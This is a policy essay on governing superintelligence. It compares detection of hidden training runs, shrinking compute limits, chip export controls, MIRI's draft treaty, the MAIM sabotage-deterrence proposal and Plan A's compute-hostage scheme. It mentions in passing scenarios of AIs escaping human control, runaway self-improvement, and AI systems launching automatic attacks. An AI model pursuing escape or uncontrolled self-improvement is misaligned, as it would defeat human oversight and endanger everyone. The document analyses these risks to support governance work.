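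The methods may fail together, for example because a government protects the project from all of them. Suppose there is a one in four chance that none can work, and that otherwise each has a 40% chance a year of finding the project. Each method still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but together they find the project within a year only 69% of the time. More time barely helps, since the figure cannot exceed 75%. Adding a sixth method of the same kind would help less than adding one that works when the others fail.

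According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), standards for nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. The five independent methods would need about 15 months to reach that level, while the methods in the second example would never reach it.

The chance of detection needed to deter a cheat depends on what the cheat expects to gain. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses a rule from the theory of inspections: a rational cheat goes ahead only if the chance of escaping, multiplied by the gain, exceeds the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty. For cheating to be worthwhile, the gain must be about five times the penalty if the chance of detection is 83%, but only a little over twice the penalty if it is 69%. If a cheat expects to gain lasting dominance over every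 other country, ordinary sanctions may be too small to deter it even when it will probably be caught.

Detection also has to come early enough to matter. The goal in the same study is to discover a training run while it is still worth finishing, because a later run with better hardware and methods eventually overtakes a slow one. If only algorithms improved, by threefold each year, a run would be worth continuing for about 11 months under the study's formula. A ban on research would lengthen that period, which would give inspectors more time but also keep a hidden run valuable for longer.

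The harm from a hidden project also depends on what other projects are doing. Plan A lets open projects continue under mutual inspection for some years. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox explain that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. MIRI's treaty would stop those projects, so even a small, slow secret project could eventually take the lead.

### Why the limits would have to keep falling

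Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better algorithms. A fixed limit on operations therefore permits more capable models every year. The table applies this rate to a model that initially needs 10^24 operations.

| Years of progress | Operations needed | H100s needed to train it in 1.2 days |
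|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 120 |

In four years, the project shrinks from a site that satellites can usually find to one that looks like any of thousands of ordinary buildings. A few months later, the same model would need fewer than 10^22 operations, and anyone could train it without asking permission. To keep the original protection, members would have to lower the limits threefold every year and monitor ever smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other parts of an agreement did, because inspectors can keep watching chips they already know about.

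Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

This is the main argument for restricting research. If a research ban slowed yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the operations needed would take about 11 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of four. A higher limit on training would be easier to accept, but less progress would be needed to make it ineffective. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10^25 or 10^27 operations. The difference between 10^24 and 10^27 equals about six years of progress at the threefold rate.

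At the threefold rate, a limit of 10^24 set in August 2025 would have had to fall to about 2.3 × 10^23 by December 2026 to offer the same protection. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that people could not greatly advance the creation of superintelligence just by running existing models. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive monitoring. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI is helping to build its successors, which makes the 2025 judgement harder to defend.

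### Liberty, cost and false alarms

The research ban is the draft's most serious restriction on liberty. Governments would punish scientists for forbidden work, monitor where they worked and let foreign officials interview them. The technical body could change which research is forbidden unless the United States or China vetoed the change, and scientists in other countries would have little say. There is precedent in American law, which has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. But the government dropped its best-known attempt to stop a magazine from publishing such information, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is constitutional.

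Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power with almost no public oversight. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but a weaker one against a treaty that limits chips but not research. Their better argument is that without a research ban, enforcing the treaty would eventually require monitoring ordinary people's computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. If they are right, governments must choose between restricting several thousand specialists now and monitoring almost everyone later. This argument depends on whether a ban would slow progress, which nobody has tested.

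Monitoring equipment would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that Plan A's would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre, or $18 million to $180 million for a site like Prometheus, which has cost $18 billion so far. The greater loss under MIRI's treaty would be the medicines, products and profits that more capable AI might have brought during decades of delay. People who put the chance of extinction at 10% are more likely to accept that loss than people who put it near zero.

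False alarms become a bigger problem as the limits fall. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Suppose a country has 400 innocent sites that resemble a hidden cluster, and a screening method wrongly flags 5% of them. Checking those 20 false alarms would use up the draft's yearly allowance of challenge inspections in that country. If lower limits raised the number of similar sites to 10,000, the method would produce 500 false alarms, which would take 25 years to check.

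Checking with a second, independent method would remove most of these errors, and a country's own police could visit many sites without using up the allowance. But a rival government might not trust the police reports. The draft lets a member act on "credible evidence" of a forbidden project before the Executive Council has reviewed the case, so a mistake about an ordinary building could lead to an attack on it.

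## Chip controls and threats of sabotage against holdouts

MIRI's draft treaty would let its members embargo outsiders and, as a last resort, attack them. States can do both without a treaty. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022, and some strategists expect major powers to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence.

### Washington's changing rules on chips

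In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China, and it normally refused to grant them. Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the government tightened the limits to cover those too. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, an even weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling in China. It reversed that decision in the summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, if the government received 25% of the revenue. He did not allow sales of Nvidia's newest chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

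Within nine months, the US government went from banning a weak chip to approving a much stronger one. Chinese developers can't rely on a supply that changes like this, which gives them a reason to buy Chinese chips even when American ones are for sale. Frequent reversals also make the controls less useful as a threat, because a holdout can hope they will be lifted.

It is hard to say how much the controls have slowed China, since nobody knows how its developers would have done without them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind in April 2025. A shortage of chips alone might have produced a larger gap. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the United States has ten times as much compute as China before the two countries make a deal. At the threefold yearly gain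 in efficiency described earlier, a tenfold shortage equals about two years of progress. If the real ratio is anything like that, Chinese developers are making up much of the difference in other ways.

*Against racing to AGI* suggests how a developer that is behind could catch up. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, and the developer can train its model on a better model's answers or steal the better model. Smuggling chips also helps, though its scale is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay untraced, but many of these may be in ordinary use.

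A country that copies a model still needs chips to run it. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a lack of compute might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. Chip controls may therefore matter more once AI does most AI research, because a country with a tenth of the chips can then run far fewer artificial researchers, and stealing another model won't close that gap.

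### Slowing a holdout or winning it over

A developer that can't buy chips makes slower progress, but it has no new reason to think that AI is dangerous or that its rivals will keep their promises. A developer that refused to cooperate because it doubted the danger will still doubt it, and one that refused because it distrusted its rivals now has more reason to distrust them.

*Against racing to AGI* defines racing partly as trying to slow down competitors. By that definition, a country that denies its rival chips while developing AI at full speed is racing, whatever it says about safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such behaviour can convince an opponent that it must race too, and that mutual restraint is impossible. They saw little sign of an all-out race when they wrote in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers were still moving between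 countries, and many leading models were free to download. Chip controls could help start such a race if they persuaded China that it was already in one.

Chip controls could also reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are made there, and a country that can't buy them loses less if a war stops their production.

The same shortage could make chip controls useful for bargaining, since a country that badly wants chips might accept inspections or limits on training to get them. For this to work, the country imposing the controls has to lift them if the holdout agrees and keep them if it doesn't. In 2025, the US government instead asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue in return for the chips and did not ask China to limit its AI development, so it gave up some of its leverage without gaining any safety.

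The leverage from chip controls also shrinks over time. Suppose a holdout would gain 10 units of value from access to foreign chips and lose 6 by joining an agreement. It will join in exchange for access as long as its own industry can replace less than 40% of the chips it would buy. If the controls help that industry replace another 10% each year, starting from nothing, the offer works for about four years. A government that wants an agreement should therefore make the offer early. It has less reason to make the offer at all if it only wants a lead.

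### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

China can't deny the United States chips, so export controls don't restrain the country in the lead, but a threat of sabotage might. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will use such threats and propose a system of deterrence based on them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

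Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state on its way to superintelligence endangers its rivals. It may lose control of the AI, which could kill everyone, or keep control and become strong enough to dominate every other country. Its rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait, starting with covert interference and escalating to open attack if necessary. Since every state can foresee this, none should attempt to dominate the others. The researchers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

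MAIM has an advantage over persuasion because it can deter even a government that thinks superintelligence is perfectly safe, as long as that government believes its rivals are frightened enough to carry out sabotage. It works less well on a company because the sabotage would come from a foreign state, which might not distinguish a reckless American laboratory from a careful one. The threat would give Washington a reason to restrain the reckless laboratory, but the careful ones would also risk being sabotaged.

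For MAIM to keep the peace, states must be able to detect a dangerous project in time and roughly agree on what counts as dangerous. They must also be able to stop the project, and to do so without starting a major war. Critics have attacked all four conditions.

### Seeing the project and drawing a line

Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what the AI inside can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be good at, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training.

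Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help, because a state could use it to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies but gets them only after making an effective threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, though that would look like blackmail.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and that most AI companies have lax security. They also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't make the projects easier to see, and a state needs good information more if it has announced that it will attack on suspicion.

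The line they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. Anthropic's experience suggests that it would be hard to tell when a rival was approaching this line. Even METR, with inside access, could not be sure whether the company's research had doubled in speed, and a foreign intelligence service would have less information. Full automation may be easier to recognise than a doubling of speed, but it would come later.

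Whether a threat of sabotage is workable depends on how quickly AI progress would give one side a decisive advantage. MIRI warns that recursive AI improvement might do so in only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put it at months to years. Delaney points out that progress must be slow enough for the rival to notice, but fast enough that the rival can't catch up by copying instead of attacking.

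A developer could also approach the line in steps too small to seem worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with a nuclear launch, which is a single, unmistakable event. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can survive some vagueness. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. This comparison only partly supports their view, because a country whose power grid has failed knows at once that something has happened, while a government watching a rival's AI improve month by month may never reach a point where it has to decide.

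To fix this, MIRI proposes moving the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor, but a state would then have to threaten force over facilities that also serve ordinary businesses.

### Stopping it without starting a war

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is easy to disrupt because it depends on huge data centres and a fragile supply chain. They say protecting them would take enough time and effort to make a developer much less competitive. Their critics doubt that disruption would be enough. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. According to MIRI, players in exercises about the AI race have often sabotaged each other's projects,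 which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

Sabotage is more likely to delay a country's AI development than to halt it. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, and an attack destroys nine tenths of them while the factories that supply it keep running. The country would regain its old level in about seven months. A year after the attack, it would have 70% of the chips it would otherwise have had, putting it only four months behind schedule. These numbers are invented, but any fast-growing industry replaces its losses quickly. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to keep attacking or widen the attack, and either would be much more like a war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make big data centres unnecessary, so deterrence could only be temporary.

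Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may decide that it has nothing to lose by trying. In terms of the inspection rule described earlier, the penalty for being caught is close to zero, so only certain failure would deter the state. The attacker could raise the penalty by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but MIRI considers such threats much more likely to escalate.

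Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Small acts of sabotage would show that its rivals were serious and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If the threats applied mainly to the riskiest methods, the state might choose safer ones. This aim is more plausible than stopping superintelligence altogether, but much smaller. MAIM would then slow a holdout, as chip controls do, but with a higher risk of war.

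That risk depends on how the victim responds. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the United States reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might never carry out its threat if it decided that American dominance was less certain and less terrible than a nuclear war. If the United States expected that, the threat would not deter it. *Against racing to AGI* describes how the danger could grow. As developers improved their defences against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would become the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report.

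Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states agree in advance on a series of escalating responses, keep talking to each other, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing for a race. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison is weak evidence about what would happen if one nuclear power attacked another.

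The analogy with the Cold War is weak for the same reason. MAD discouraged a first strike because the victim could always hit back, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic that prevented nuclear war. He and his co-authors at RAND had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAD and MAIM work differently, but say MAIM only has to prevent the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

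Delaney has put numbers on the disagreement, starting with a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. Even a 39% chance would be a poor basis for a safety policy with no fallback.

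Two proposals from RAND would abandon such threats. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while each keeps up with the other and protects its society and infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to make the United States resilient enough to survive whatever advanced AI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Both would probably lower the risk of war. But they leave the holdout free to continue, which is reasonable only if AI progresses gradually, as Mazarr expects, and if no single project could cause a disaster that resilience can't contain. Spreading out and concealing data centres would also make any later agreement harder to verify.

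### Compute as a hostage in Plan A

MAIM might be more stable if the two sides had agreed on the rules. That is part of the idea behind Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under the plan, the United States and China stop improving AI software but keep building data centres. They enforce the deal through an arrangement called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other keeps sending permission. If one government catches the other cheating, it can shut down or destroy the other's data centres.

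This answers several objections to MAIM. Negotiators set the limits, inspectors check them, and each side has accepted in advance that the other may act. The threat also covers nearly all of the cheating side's compute.

But Forethought, which is sympathetic to the plan, thinks it creates danger for later. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI improvement about five times as fast.

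| If the deal breaks down in | Growth in compute since 2030 | How long a runaway improvement would take, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | Less than a day |

Inspectors would have to catch a cheat, and a government would have to act, within that time. A delay of a few days could let the cheat copy its new AI somewhere safe before losing its data centres.

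Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would presumably destroy China's in return. Fear of retaliation might therefore hold China back, as it does nuclear powers, and the United States could cheat without being punished. The exchange would also leave China further behind the United States. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but it would have a tenth as much if both lost their active data centres and fell back on the older chips they had kept in storage. Enforcing the deal could also mean destroying factories and robots, since a cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly. Forethought notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied against export controls, and expects far stronger resistance to destroying most of the physical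 economy.

One remedy it suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems attack automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would remove the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm. A forum essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A lacks a procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything, and that countries would hesitate to sign an agreement without one. Ordinary treaties start with complaints, hearings and small penalties, and Plan A would need the same.

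### Whether threats help cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two alternatives to racing, deterrence and cooperation. They make their case by changing the payoffs of a two-player race step by step. In every version, a player that holds back while the other races gets 0.

| Assumption added | Both hold back | Racing past a rival that holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 |
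| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring lasting dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Deterrence and cooperation make restraint safer | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The game begins as a prisoner's dilemma and ends as a stag hunt. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and the last step partly assumes that cooperation is feasible, which a sceptic would dispute. The table still suggests when a threat is useful. As with trade penalties, the threatened loss must exceed the gain from racing, which is only 1 in the second row but far larger for a player that expects to rule the world. Deterrence is therefore most reliable against states that are only mildly tempted to race, which are also the easiest to persuade.

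They also suggest that the two approaches could strengthen each other, since deterrence would give researchers more time and cooperation would let them achieve more in it. If superintelligence were three years away and each year brought one unit of safety progress, two extra years from deterrence would raise the total from 3 to 5. Doubling the yearly progress through cooperation would instead raise it from 3 to 6. Doing both would raise it to 10, a gain of 7, compared with 5 for the two separate gains added together.

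But if the threats made cooperation impossible, the total would be 5, less than cooperation could have achieved without them. *Against racing to AGI* therefore firmly supports cooperation but leaves open whether states should pursue deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident in deterrence because they think wary states will accept inspections only under pressure. Delaney agrees that once mutual threats exist, both sides have an interest in better verification, since each would otherwise be tempted to break out first.

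### Hidden developers and open models

Nobody can sabotage a project they haven't found, so MAIM does not work against hidden developers, and it may even lead some developers to hide. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States protects its AI projects, makes their progress hard to judge and promises severe retaliation for any attack. A state that adopted this strategy would be using secrecy to defeat deterrence.

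Chip controls do better than threats of sabotage, because a seller that checks every customer can refuse developers that nobody has identified as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chips and restrict exports to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. These controls still don't stop a state that makes its own chips or a small group that needs only a few. Forethought's preferred alternative to Plan A would freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly, but Forethought points out that software discoveries are more likely than hardware to leak to covert projects.

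Neither chip controls nor threats of sabotage can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A shortage of chips limits how many copies a holdout can run and how far it can develop the model, but attacking the original developer after the release would achieve nothing. If a developer six months behind the frontier publishes everything it makes, every holdout is at most six months behind too, unless it lacks the chips to run the model.

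Open models reduce one of the dangers that MAIM is supposed to prevent, which is one state dominating the rest. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that even stealing a rival's model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Publishing a model narrows the gap for everybody. But it also gives a capable system to people whom no government can deter, because no government knows who they are.
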